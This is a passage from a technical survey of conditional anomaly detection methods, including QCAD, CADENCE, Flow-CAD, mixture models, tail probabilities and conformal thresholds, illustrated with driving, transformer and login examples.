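One per cent of the probability lies between each percentile and the next, so the interval between them is narrow where speeds are common and wide where they are rare. QCAD scores an observed value by the width of the interval that contains it. In the example with two groups of drivers on ice, the intervals near 10 mph are about a tenth of a mile per hour wide. The car doing 25 mph falls into the interval that spans the gap between the groups. That interval is about 20 mph wide, so the car now scores about 200 times as high as a typical driver.

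A value below the lowest percentile or above the highest falls into no interval. QCAD gives it the width of the widest interval, multiplied by

1 + (distance beyond the edge) / (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

When Li and van Leeuwen left out this multiplier, all values outside the range got the same score. In five runs on one synthetic data set, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.39 to 0.57.

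The width has its own weakness, because it is roughly 0.01 divided by the conditional density, which depends on how variable the context is. If speeds have a standard deviation of 3 mph on ice and 12 mph on dry roads, the interval containing the average speed is four times as wide on dry roads as on ice. A car on ice has to be 1.7 standard deviations from the average speed there to score as high as a car going exactly the average speed on a dry road. About one in ten speeds on ice is that far from the average, so QCAD partly brings back the problem of unequal spread. Dividing each width by the typical width in the same context would be one way to reduce this problem.

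### Keeping one feature from dominating

QCAD rescales every behaviour feature to run from 0 to 1, scores each separately and averages the results. Rescaling makes widths comparable between features, but a single extreme value could still decide the ranking, which Li and van Leeuwen call the dictator effect. For example, a record with a width of 0.9 in one of five features and 0.01 in the other four averages about 0.19, so it ranks above a record with a width of 0.08 in all five.

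QCAD therefore caps each feature's score at 0.1. If a feature were spread evenly between 0 and 1, every interval would be 0.01 wide, so the cap is ten times that width. With the cap, the averages become 0.03 and 0.08, and the record that is moderately odd in every feature ranks higher.

On most of the data sets tested, caps between 0.03 and 0.1 improved precision compared with no cap. However, the test anomalies were made by changing every behaviour feature of the chosen records, which favours a cap. A machine with one broken sensor and twenty healthy ones would be harder to detect with a cap, since the broken sensor's capped score would be averaged with twenty ordinary ones.

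Because the score is an average over features, a user can see which feature raised it. Li and van Leeuwen applied QCAD to 532 footballers from the 2020–21 English Premier League season, using position, age and playing time as context, and goals and assists as behaviour. Patrick Bamford's 17 goals and 7 assists put him far from most players, but QCAD treated him as normal for his context. Matheus Pereira, with 11 goals and 6 assists, was among the ten most anomalous, mainly because he scored far more goals than similar players.

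Scoring the features separately means that QCAD, like ROCOD, can miss an odd pair such as the plant's pressure and temperature.

### Predicting every feature from the rest

ROCOD and QCAD need someone to specify which features are context. Another family of methods avoids this by treating each feature in turn as the behaviour, predicting it from the other features and combining the results. *Dependency-based Anomaly Detection* describes several of them. Cross-feature analysis, an intrusion detector for networks in which mobile devices relay each other's messages, sorts continuous values into bands and then trains a classifier for each feature. Its better-performing version averages the probabilities the classifiers gave the observed values, and a low average signals an anomaly. FRaC works on continuous values directly. It predicts each feature with three kinds of regression model and adds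 up the surprise, −log p, of the observed values.

With hundreds of features, using all the others as predictors is slow and can make the predictions worse. *LoPAD* (2020) uses only each feature's Markov blanket. In a graph whose arrows show which features depend directly on which, the blanket consists of a feature's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know these, the remaining features carry no further information about it. LoPAD predicts each feature with bagged trees and adds up only the deviations above a threshold, so that many small deviations in ordinary features are less likely to hide a large one. QCAD's cap guards against the opposite danger, and which danger matters more depends on whether faults usually affect one feature or many.

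These methods can catch anomalies that a fixed division into context and behaviour would miss. *Wisdom of the Contexts* gives the example of a heating system. High heat use is suspicious in summer, so heat use is the behaviour and outdoor temperature is the context. A broken valve lets through too much hot water for the amount of heat used, so heat use becomes the context. A method that predicts every feature from the rest can catch both faults. It will still miss an anomaly in a feature that doesn't depend on any other. *LogDP* (2021), a detector for computer system logs, treats such features separately because some messages appear only when something has gone wrong, and no other message predicts them.

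On the driving log, predicting each feature from the other gives these surprises, in bits:

| Moment | Surprise of the speed given the surface | Surprise of the surface given the speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, slow | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Dry, fast | 1.32 | 0.00 | 1.32 |
| Icy, slow | 0.01 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Icy, fast | 7.97 | 10.89 | 18.86 |
| Flooded, slow | 0.00 | 11.60 | 11.60 |

The sum ranks fast driving on ice well above slow driving on a flooded road, which the joint score could not do. But slow driving on a flooded road still ranks second, entirely because floods are rare during slow driving. The surface contributes the largest part of the score for fast driving on ice, so a report of the most surprising feature would identify the ice rather than the speed.

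A correct feature can score as more anomalous than the wrong one, even when either could plausibly be wrong. In the invented population of heights and weights, suppose a person's height and weight are both 1.31 standard deviations above average, but a clerk mistakenly records the height as average. The weight is then 3.0 conditional standard deviations too high given the recorded height, while the recorded height is 2.7 conditional standard deviations too low given the weight. The weight gets the higher score although it is correct, because an error in one feature also distorts the prediction of every feature predicted from it.

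Lu and colleagues use an encoder to turn each record into a set of weighted sums of its features, and a pre-trained model called TabPFN predicts each sum from the others. Predicting the original features instead reduced the average AUROC from 83.2% to 72.0% on the data sets with at most 100 features. Because the sums are linear, Lu and colleagues can trace a high score back to the original features, but each sum combines several features, so the trace divides the score among them. Neither this method nor the simpler ones can distinguish a person who is heavy for their height from a clerk's mistake using the numbers alone.

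## How can the whole conditional distribution be modelled?

A model of the whole conditional distribution p(y | x) describes how likely each combination of behaviour features y is in a given context x, so it can catch anomalies that simpler methods miss. A residual measured from an average misses a car doing 25 mph when one group of drivers goes slower and another goes faster. Methods that score one behaviour feature at a time miss an odd pair of pressure and temperature readings. The full distribution is hard to learn when most exact contexts occur only once in the data.

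### Two mixtures and a mapping

Song and colleagues dealt with this in 2007 by grouping similar contexts. Their method uses Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters called components, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data. One mixture, U, describes the context features, and another, V, describes the behaviour features. A table of probabilities p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) gives the chance that the behaviour comes from component j of V when the context comes from component i of U.

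The thesis *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* explains the model as a story about how each record arises. One component of U produces the context. A throw of a die, weighted by that component's row of the table, then picks a component of V, which produces the behaviour. Nobody knows which component produced a given context, so the score averages over all of them:

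f(y | x) = Σᵢ p(Uᵢ | x) Σⱼ p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) N(y; Vⱼ)

Here p(Uᵢ | x) is the probability that component i produced the context x, and N(y; Vⱼ) is the density of component j at the observed behaviour. A low f indicates an anomaly.

Suppose the grip of the road has two equally common components, slippery (centred on 2) and dry (centred on 8), both with a standard deviation of 1. Speed has three components, and the mapping is:

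| Context component | 10 mph (s.d. 2) | 40 mph (s.d. 2) | 60 mph (s.d. 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At grip 2, the context almost certainly comes from the slippery component. Speeds of 10 mph and 40 mph then each have a density of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per mph. The density at 25 mph is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the car that had a residual of zero now gets by far the worst score of the three.

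A weakness of this model is that grip affects speed only through the choice of a component of U. In the same example, at grip 5, halfway between the two centres, the model predicts that half the cars will drive as if on ice and half as if on a dry road, rather than at intermediate speeds. It gives 10 mph a density of 0.05, twice that of 60 mph. Approximating a smooth trend, such as speed rising steadily with grip, therefore takes many components, whereas a regression needs only a slope and an intercept.

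Song and colleagues proposed three ways to fit the model, all using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. To fit the mapping, the expectation step calculates the probability that each pair of components produced each record. The maximisation step then sets p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) to the share of Uᵢ's records that came from Vⱼ. One version fits everything at once, another fits all the Gaussians together and then the mapping, and the third fits each mixture separately and then the mapping. The procedure finds a local optimum, so a different starting point can give a different model.

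### What the mixtures assume and cost

Catterson, McArthur and Moss (2010), in *On-Line Conditional Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Data for Transformer Monitoring*, applied the method to two ageing transformers at a British substation. For the oil in the older transformer, the context was air temperature, load current, solar radiation, wind speed and wind direction, and the behaviour was the oil's temperature, moisture and hydrogen level.

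The method needs a lot of preparation. When features rise and fall together, a component's covariance matrix cannot be inverted and the fit fails, so the engineers could use only one of the three wind-speed measures and one of the three load-current phases. Because some readings did not look like a mixture of bell curves, the engineers sorted each feature's values into 400 equal bins before fitting. To choose the number of components, they tried between 5 and 17 for each mixture and settled on 16 for the context and 14 for the oil, partly by looking at the fit.

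Each pass of the mapping step needs one probability for every record and every pair of components. Two months of five-minute readings and 16 × 14 pairs require about 4 million probabilities, which is manageable. But the amount of computation grows with the product of the two mixture sizes, and complicated data need more components in both mixtures.

The user also has to set the threshold. Song and colleagues suggested estimating what share of the training data is anomalous and setting the threshold to flag that share. Catterson and colleagues found that an estimate of 1% would raise three alarms a day, which was far too many, and they saw nothing wrong in the training data. They instead set the threshold by experiment at 10⁻²⁰. Over the next year the model raised 21 alarms, all of which they traced to faults in sensors or data logging. One alarm came from a moisture reading of 10.1 parts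 per million between readings of 62.8 and 61.8. The transformers developed no faults that year, so the trial did not test whether the method could detect one.

### Unusual combinations of categories

A Gaussian mixture needs numerical data, but many records consist of names and codes. In *Detecting Patterns of Anomalies*, Das (2009) worked on records of shipping containers entering the United States. Each record had ten attributes, including the country of origin, the port, the commodity and the shipper. There were more than 4,000 shippers, and over 20% of the records had a shipper that appeared only once in the training data. A model of the joint distribution gives all of those records a low probability, which is of little use to a customs officer.

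Das instead looked for combinations with a very low ratio of observed to expected frequency, the measure that is the same whichever feature we condition on. The two parts of a combination, a and b, can each be a set of values. For example, a could be a shipper and a weight, and b a country and a commodity. Ten attributes give 175 sets of up to three attributes. The algorithm compares every pair of sets that share no attribute, skips pairs that are nearly independent, and takes the smallest ratio as the record's score.

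Das adds 1 to each count and 2 to the total so that a combination with no occurrences does not automatically get a ratio of zero. In the driving log, this raises the ratio for fast driving on a flooded road from zero to 0.88, which is unremarkable, while the ratio for fast driving on ice is still only 0.016. The correction also prevents alarms based on very few records. Because the corrected count of a combination is at least 1, the ratio can fall below 0.02 only if each of the two values has occurred at least 50 times. A shipper seen once can therefore never trigger this test, so a smuggler using a new company name could be detected only through some other attribute.

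Another version calculates the ratio only among records that share a third set of values, c, so it measures how much b reduces the frequency of a among those records.

To test the method, Das altered 1,000 of 10,000 container records by redrawing some of their values at random. The ratio test beat both a Bayesian network, which models the joint distribution, and a program that learns association rules. This comparison favoured the ratio test because redrawing values breaks up the usual combinations, which is what the ratio is designed to detect. When the anomalies were instead real records from a year later, a test for rare combinations did best and the ratio test came second.

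The ratio still misses behaviour that is equally rare in every context, such as reversing down a carriageway. Detecting it requires estimating the conditional probability itself.

### CADENCE

For records with many categories, *CADENCE* (Amin, Garg and Coskun, 2019) estimates the conditional probability with a neural network. Its intended use is computer security, where a login in the middle of the night from an obscure browser is rare among millions of users but may be routine for one of them.

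In their main experiment the context is the user, and the behaviour consists of the authentication type, the source computer and the destination computer. The method splits the conditional probability of a login into three factors, each of which covers one feature:

p(type | user) × p(source | user, type) × p(destination | user, type, source)

This factorisation is exact, and it keeps the dependence among the behaviour features. If a user often works from one computer and often connects to a particular server, but never from that computer, then a connection between the two gets a low factor for the destination. The order of the features makes no difference in theory, but in practice some orders detect anomalies better than others. Amin and colleagues chose theirs by trial and did not explain the difference.

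The factors for the two computers each cover thousands of possible values, whose probabilities should sum to 1 in every context. Calculating that sum for every training event would be slow. The method avoids it with noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the problem into one of telling real events from fakes. For every real event, the program makes K fakes by replacing one feature with a value drawn according to its overall frequency, q. If p is the true conditional probability of a value, the chance that an event with that value is real is

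p / (p + Kq)

For example, suppose a server receives 1% of all logins, and K is 10. If a classifier correctly gives a login by a certain user to that server an 80% chance of being real, p must be 0.4, because 0.4 / (0.4 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8. The network estimates log p, the formula converts this estimate into a chance of being real, and training adjusts the network to separate real events from fakes as well as it can. With unlimited data, the estimates converge on the true probabilities. With limited data, they may not sum to exactly 1.

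The network represents each value by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns during training. Users who behave alike end up with similar embeddings, so the network's predictions for a user with few logins draw on the habits of similar users. The anomaly score is −log P(a | c), where a is the behaviour and c the context. It equals the sum of the negative log probabilities of the separate factors.

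Adding the factors treats them as equally reliable. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, instead weight the parts of a similar model by reliability, estimated from either all the data or only records like the one being scored. The method in *MCODE* (2015) keeps each record's behaviour-feature scores as a list and looks for outliers among the lists.

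Amin and colleagues tested CADENCE on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of hired testers had broken into accounts. They trained on eight days and tested on the ninth, using three samples of about a million logins that each contained the same 261 hostile ones. After 30 passes through the training data, CADENCE's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.30, 0.25 and 0.19, against 0.16, 0.18 and 0.10 for APE, a model of the joint distribution trained in a similar way. Amin and colleagues attribute the gain to conditioning.

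The CADENCE paper's own synthetic data suggest that modelling the conditional distribution instead of the joint one explains only part of its advantage over APE. Every context in those data was equally common, so an exact joint model and an exact conditional model would rank events identically. CADENCE still found more of the anomalies than APE, with a precision of 58% against 40% on the easiest data set, so some of its advantage comes from estimating probabilities better. On the hardest set, where every feature depended on all the others, precision was only 13% against 11%.

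### Flow-CAD

CADENCE requires discrete events. Flow-CAD, by Li and colleagues, models numerical behaviour features, though the context can also include categories. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to gradually turn random noise into realistic data.

Training on one record starts with a random point z, drawn from a standard bell curve with one number for each behaviour feature. A straight path runs from z at time 0 to the record's behaviour b at time 1, and the program picks a random time t on it. The position at that time is

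x_t = (1 − t)z + tb

The velocity along the path is constant at b − z. A neural network is trained to predict this velocity from the position x_t, the context c and the time t; z and b are not inputs. Many paths from different records in the same context pass through the same position, so the network can at best predict their average velocity. Training minimises the squared error over 1,000 passes through the whole table. The resulting map from positions, contexts and times to velocities is called a velocity field, and one network serves every context.

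To score a record, the program draws new noise and compares the predicted velocity with the true one. Suppose a single behaviour feature follows a standard bell curve in the given context, the noise is z = −1 and the time is t = 0.25. For a record two standard deviations above average, b is 2, the true velocity is 3 and the best prediction is 0.2, so the residual is 2.8. For a record at the average, the true velocity is 1 and the best prediction is 0.6, so the residual is 0.4. Behaviour that is unusual for the context lies on paths that few training records followed, so the average velocity there is usually far from its true velocity.

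The score then takes four more steps:

1. Divide the residual for each behaviour column by that column's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their own median. This puts pressure and temperature on a comparable scale.
2. Clip the result at 10, so that one wild value cannot decide the ranking. (QCAD's cap has the same purpose.)
3. Add the clipped residuals of all the columns.
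4. Average over 16 draws of noise with 16 times on each path, which makes 256 evaluations of the network.

The averaging is necessary because even a normal record can have a large residual for an unlucky draw of noise. Li and colleagues show that extra draws of noise help more than extra times, since times on one path share the same noise. Scores still vary somewhat between runs. When they scored the same tables twice, the two lists of the top 5% of records typically overlapped by 80%, and by 91% with 64 draws of noise.

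The score is a sum over columns, so each column contributes its average clipped residual. In a table about the energy efficiency of buildings, the two behaviour columns of one anomalous row contributed 4.1 and 2.4, whereas neither contributed more than about 0.4 in a normal row with a similar context. The network receives all the behaviour features together, so the method can also detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. When it does, a correct column can also raise the score, as the correct weight did after the clerk's mistake. In tests on 20 data sets, Flow-CAD had the best average rank of 14 detectors.

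Its scaling doesn't correct for unequal spread. The median absolute deviation comes from the whole table, so it is the same for ice and for dry roads. For a context with a standard bell curve, Li and colleagues calculate that the average squared residual, before scaling and clipping, is (π/4)(1 + b²). Extending the calculation to a context with standard deviation σ, and a record k standard deviations from its average, gives

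(π/4) σ (1 + k²)

If speeds have a standard deviation of 3 mph on ice and 12 mph on dry roads, a car at the average speed on a dry road gets the same anomaly score as a car 1.7 standard deviations from the average on ice. QCAD has almost the same distortion. Flow-CAD's actual score uses absolute residuals instead of squared ones, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

### Why density is a poor score across contexts

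The distortion is worse for a detector that uses the conditional density directly, as Song and colleagues' does. A density is a probability per unit, so it depends on how widely the probability is spread. Compare cars on cruise control, whose speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1 mph around the set speed, with city traffic, where the standard deviation is 10 mph:

| Car | Density per mph | Tail probability |
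|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, at the average | 3.99 | 1 |
| Cruise control, 3 standard deviations out | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| City, at the average | 0.040 | 1 |
| City, 3 standard deviations out | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

The most ordinary car in the city has a lower conditional density than a highly unusual car on cruise control, so any threshold that flags the cruise-control car also flags every car in the city.

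A density also depends on the units of measurement. Catterson and colleagues' threshold of 10⁻²⁰ applies to a density per degree Celsius, per ppm of moisture and per ppm of hydrogen. If they had measured temperature in Fahrenheit, every density would have been divided by 1.8, so the threshold would have had to change too.

Probabilities of categories have no units, but they also depend on how spread out the distribution is. Suppose an administrator logs in to 1,000 machines equally often, while a clerk uses one machine 99.5% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Every login by the administrator has a surprise of 10 bits. The clerk's unusual login has only 7.6 bits, so CADENCE's score would rank it as less anomalous than all of the administrator's routine logins.

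The remedy is the tail probability, which is the chance, in the same context, of behaviour at least as unlikely as the behaviour observed:

tail(y | x) = P( p(Y | x) ≤ p(y | x) )

Here Y is a random behaviour drawn from the conditional distribution. In the table above, both cars at 3 standard deviations get 0.003 and both average cars get 1. The clerk's unusual login gets 0.005 and every login by the administrator gets 1. For a single bell curve, this score gives the same ranking as the size of the residual divided by the context's standard deviation.

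Das uses the same idea for categories, without a context. The q-value of a value is the total frequency of all values that are as rare or rarer. A shipper seen once in 90,000 containers has a surprise of 16 bits, but over 20% of containers have such a shipper, so the q-value is above 0.2 and does not justify an alarm. The q-value becomes a conditional tail probability if it is calculated only among records with the same context.

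When a distribution has several peaks, the values that count as "at least as unlikely" can lie between the peaks as well as at the extremes. For the two groups of drivers on ice, 25 mph is the median speed, so a test based only on how close a value is to the top or bottom of the range would treat it as perfectly normal. The definition above ranks values by density instead, which gives 25 mph a tail probability below one in a trillion. *Detecting Clusters of Anomalies on Low-Dimensional Feature Subsets* (2015) describes another solution for network traffic data. It measures how extreme a value is relative to each component of a Gaussian mixture, for single features and for pairs.

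A program can easily approximate the tail probability under a mixture model by drawing 10,000 behaviours from the model for the given context and finding the fraction whose density is no higher than that of the observed behaviour. This method can't distinguish very small tail probabilities, but those are not very reliable anyway because they depend on the shape of the model far from any data. Ranking by density can also give different results for a quantity and its logarithm, so an analyst who records log income may flag different people from one who records income.

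With a tail probability, the analyst also knows the false alarm rate in advance, provided the model is right. A threshold of 1% then flags about 1% of normal records in each context, which may still be too many, as it was for the transformers.

### Can a deep model's likelihood be trusted?

Neural networks can learn densities far more complicated than a mixture of bell curves, but Li and colleagues warn that the networks' likelihoods can be unreliable for detecting anomalies. The best-known evidence, which they cite, is a 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues. In that paper, image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

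Part of the problem arises even when the density is exactly right. With 100 independent behaviour features, all standardised for the context, the record with every feature exactly at its average has the highest density. But the squared distance of a normal record from the centre is about 100, and fewer than one record in 100,000 has a squared distance below 50. The all-average record is therefore very unusual, and a faulty logger that replaces missing readings with averages would produce it. Its tail probability is 1, so the remedy for unequal spread doesn't help here.

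Li and colleagues respond that Flow-CAD never calculates a likelihood. Doing so would mean following the velocity field backwards from the record to the noise and adding up how much the field expands or compresses the surrounding space along the way. The residual takes much less computation and avoids any errors in that calculation.

However, a score that avoids the likelihood can still share its faults. Li and colleagues prove that, for a single bell curve, their residual score ranks records exactly as the likelihood does. With 100 independent features, the score is the sum of 100 such terms, so the record with every sensor at its average again gets the lowest possible anomaly score. The residual may do better than the likelihood on more complicated data, but their proof doesn't cover such data, and they don't compare the two scores on the same trained model.

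They also acknowledge that the score has no probability scale and can vary between data sets. The trained network could supply one, since it can generate behaviours for any context by starting from noise and following the velocity field forwards. If 1,000 generated behaviours were scored, the share scoring at least as high as the observed record would be a tail probability. Because this compares the record with normal scores in the same context, it would correct for the difference between ice and dry roads. Checking records that scored lower than nearly all the generated behaviours would also catch the faulty logger. At 256 evaluations per behaviour, this would take about 256,000 evaluations of the network per context, and the generated behaviours would be only as good as the training data for that context.

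## What happens when the context itself is rare or new?

The driving log's figure of 0% for fast driving on a flooded road comes from only two moments, both slow. If the true rate of fast driving were p, both moments would be slow with probability (1 − p)², which stays above 5% until p reaches 78%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore 78%. Even if cars drove on flooded roads exactly as they do on dry ones, both moments would be slow 36% of the time.

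| Road surface | Moments | Fast moments | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,498 | 3,800 | 40% | 41% |
| Icy | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Flooded | 2 | 0 | 0% | 78% |

A slow car on ice and a slow car on a flooded road both get a surprise score close to zero. The 500 moments recorded on ice show that slow driving is normal there, but there is too little data from flooded roads to know what is normal. A fast car on a flooded road would get the most extreme score possible on equally little evidence. It would take 299 flooded moments, all slow, to bring the upper limit on the chance of fast driving there below 1%.

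Some contexts are missing from a dataset because they are rare, and others because of how people collected the data. Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, judge the width of a patient's aorta given age, sex, height and weight, and note that overweight children may not appear in such data. They distinguish uncertainty from the variation in aortas among people of the same age and build, which more data won't reduce, from uncertainty due to a lack of similar patients, which shrinks as data accumulate.

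Some detectors are designed not to raise alerts in an unfamiliar context. In *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2026) look for unusual yes-or-no outcomes, such as decisions about patients, by comparing each case with similar ones. A simplified version codes outcomes as +1 or −1 and averages those of similar cases, with weights that fall quickly with distance. If a case with outcome +1 is far from all others, its neighbours may have a total weight of only 0.01. If they all have outcome −1, the weighted average is still −1, which looks as decisive as an average over hundreds of close neighbours.

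Valko and colleagues therefore give every case an imaginary neighbour with outcome 0 and a small fixed weight. If that weight is 0.1, the isolated case's vote shrinks from −1 to −0.09, while a case with a total weight of 10 keeps a vote of −0.99. This prevents false alarms about isolated cases, but a low score can now mean either that the outcome was normal or that there was nothing to compare it with.

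### Confident predictions outside the data

A table of counts at least shows how few examples a context has, but a regression returns a prediction for any context. Suppose the car also measures the depth of water on the road and has nine records, one at each whole millimetre from 0 to 8. Least squares fits the line speed = 60 − 1.5 × depth, with a spread s of 1 mph. The car then drives into water 30 mm deep. The line predicts 15 mph, so if the car is doing 15 mph, its residual is zero and it looks normal.

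The divisor s√(1 + h) gives some warning. At 30 mm the leverage h is 1/9 + (30 − 4)²/60 = 11.4, so the divisor is 3.5 mph, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 7 to 23 mph. But the formula assumes that the line stays straight, so it allows for error in the slope but not for the possibility that most drivers stop when the water reaches 20 mm. At 150 mm the line predicts −165 mph, which is obviously impossible.

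A regression tree makes a different mistake. For water deeper than any in the data, it predicts the average speed in the leaf that holds the deepest observations. If that leaf contains the moments at 7 and 8 mm, the prediction is about 49 mph, so a car entering a flood at 49 mph has a residual of about zero. The line and the tree nearly agree within the data but differ by 34 mph at 30 mm.

More complex detectors have the same problem. QCAD compares a record with the most similar ones it has, even if they are quite different, and ROCOD falls back on its regression when a record has no neighbours. A neural network trained to model p(y | x) still returns a density when the context is unlike anything in its training data.

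### Borrowing from similar contexts

One remedy is to use data from contexts that resemble the new one, most simply by adding imaginary moments to the flooded row. If we add 50 with the same rate of fast driving as on ice, the estimated rate for floods is 0.2/52, or 0.4%. If we add 50 with the rate for dry roads, it is 20/52, or 38%. The two real moments barely affect either estimate, so whether fast driving through a flood counts as an anomaly depends on which surface the analyst thinks a flood resembles. With 1,000 flooded moments, all slow, the estimates would be much closer, at 0.02% and 1.9%, but still on opposite sides of a 1% threshold.

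CADENCE learns which users are alike, so the analyst does not have to make this choice. But it needs some logins from a user to do this, and a new user has none.

### Uncertainty that grows away from the data

A detector can also measure how much its prediction depends on the choice of model by fitting several models, called an ensemble, to the same data. Where their predictions differ widely, the data don't determine the answer. This works only if the models extrapolate in different ways. At 30 mm, a line and a tree differ by 34 mph, but straight lines fitted to resampled versions of the nine moments would differ by only 3 or 4 mph, and resampled trees by even less. An ensemble of similar models can therefore produce predictions that are close together but wrong.

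A Gaussian process is a model in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data. It treats the unknown curve of speed against depth as random, and assumes that the curve's values at nearby depths are strongly correlated while those at distant depths are nearly independent. Suppose the data fix the expected speed at 8 mm exactly. Using that point alone, the uncertainty at another depth is

τ√(1 − ρ²)

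where τ is the uncertainty before seeing any data and ρ is the correlation between the two depths. Suppose τ is 10 mph, and the correlation is 0.61 for depths 5 mm apart and 0.14 for depths 10 mm apart. The uncertainty is then 8 mph at a depth of 13 mm, 9.9 mph at 18 mm, and very nearly 10 mph at any greater depth. Those figures depend on how quickly the correlation falls. If it fell much more slowly, the model would be far more confident at 30 mm, with no data there to correct it.

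Bindini and colleagues use two Gaussian processes, one for the expected behaviour and one for the logarithm of its standard deviation. Their anomaly score is the residual divided by the standard deviation. Because both estimates are uncertain, the score has a probability distribution, and they report its average and the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability. Across five benchmark data sets, records with more isolated contexts tended to have wider intervals, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.73.

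They also tested whether a detector does better if it skips the records for which its results are least certain. They measured its performance after leaving out the 5% of test records with the widest intervals. On data about the strength of concrete, the AUROC was 92%, compared with 86% when the detector skipped the 5% with the most unusual contexts instead. Skipping by interval width did better on four of the five data sets and tied on the fifth.

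However, the interval's width depends on the residual as well as the context. The score divides the residual by an uncertain standard deviation, so among records in the same context, those with larger residuals get wider intervals. Part of the improvement may therefore come from skipping records whose behaviour was hard to judge, rather than records in sparse contexts.

### Checking the context first

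A detector can use two steps to avoid confusing unusual behaviour with an unfamiliar context. It first checks whether the context is familiar, for example by counting similar training cases or measuring the uncertainty of the prediction. If the context is familiar, the detector tests whether the behaviour fits it. Otherwise, it reports that the context is unfamiliar and does not classify the behaviour.

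Under this rule, the result for any car on a flooded road is "unfamiliar context", whatever its speed. The response can then depend on the application. A driverless car might stop and call for help, while outbreak software might ignore the hundred-year-old patient.

The familiarity check is a joint test on the context features, so it has the usual weaknesses of one. It has to cover combinations, or it would miss unfamiliar pairs such as the robot's two readings on lava. But if it requires an exact match on every feature, almost everything becomes unfamiliar. Ten yes-or-no context features have 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 moments would give fewer than ten per combination on average. King conditions on a single feature partly to avoid this. The check can also use only what the car records. If the log had a single category for all wet roads, a flood would look familiar.

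Sometimes the context is an estimate. Suppose 40% of cars drive fast on dry roads and 0.4% do on ice, and a camera gives a 90% chance that the road is dry and a 10% chance that it is icy. The probability of fast driving is then 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.004, or 36%, so a fast car looks ordinary even though it may be speeding on ice. Wilkinghoff and colleagues list designing decision rules for cases where both the context and the behaviour are uncertain as an open challenge.

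### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate, whichever model produced the scores. In the version that Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studies, the analyst fits the model to one part of the normal data and calculates scores for another part, the calibration set. With n calibration cases, a new case gets the p-value

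p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

For example, if 4 of 999 calibration moments score at least as high as the new moment, p is 5/1000, or 0.005, and a test at the 1% level raises an alarm. If the new moment is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it lands in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. This limit holds even if the data don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model misses more anomalies. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning agents.

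With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at the 1% level needs at least 99 cases. With exactly 99, the new score has to be higher than all of theirs. The 1% false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. About one set in twenty gives an actual false alarm rate above 3% when it has 99 cases, or above 1.6% when it has 999.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that undetected anomalies in the calibration set usually make the test miss more anomalies. With 99 calibration cases, one undetected anomaly that scores higher than the new case raises the p-value from 0.01 to 0.02, so a test with a threshold of 0.01 no longer flags the new case.

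### An average over contexts

The guarantee also averages over contexts. Ice makes up 5% of the driving log, so a detector that raised false alarms on 20% of normal icy moments and no others would have an overall false alarm rate of 1%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

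A guarantee that holds only on average doesn't correct for unequal spread either. With the earlier standard deviations of 12 mph on dry roads and 3 mph on ice, the 1% threshold for plain residuals over the whole log is about 31 mph, which is more than ten standard deviations on ice.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that if the overall error rate is at most α, contexts with an error rate above α/δ make up at most a share δ of all cases. At a 1% target, at most 10% of cases can come from contexts with a false alarm rate above 10%. The same reasoning limits the rate for ice to 20%. Floods make up 0.02% of the log, so their maximum is 5,000%, which is no limit. At this target, the bound gives no information about any context that accounts for less than 1% of cases.

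### Why a guarantee for every context is impossible

Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee a 1% false alarm rate in every context if the context features are continuous and we assume nothing about the data. The proof adapts an argument by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose the car measures grip very precisely, and a new moment has a grip of 4.137. No earlier moment had exactly that grip. The data therefore can't rule out that every car drives at 120 mph when grip is within a tiny band around 4.137, and drives as usual otherwise.

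Suppose a method guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1% in every possible world, including one where 120 mph is normal within a certain band of grip. In that world, it can flag 120 mph in the band at most 1% of the time. If the band is narrow enough, the training data from that world and the real one will almost certainly look the same, so the method can't flag 120 mph more often in the real world either. The same argument applies to any other speed, so the method would catch real anomalies in the band no more often than it raised false alarms.

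Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group of contexts that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They show that essentially nothing beats the crude solution of tightening the overall error rate from α to αδ. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases requires an overall rate of 0.1%. With bell-shaped residuals, that raises the threshold from 2.6 to 3.3 standard deviations. Covering groups as rare as floods requires an overall rate of 2 in a million, which raises the threshold to 4.8 standard deviations, and setting it takes 499,999 calibration cases.

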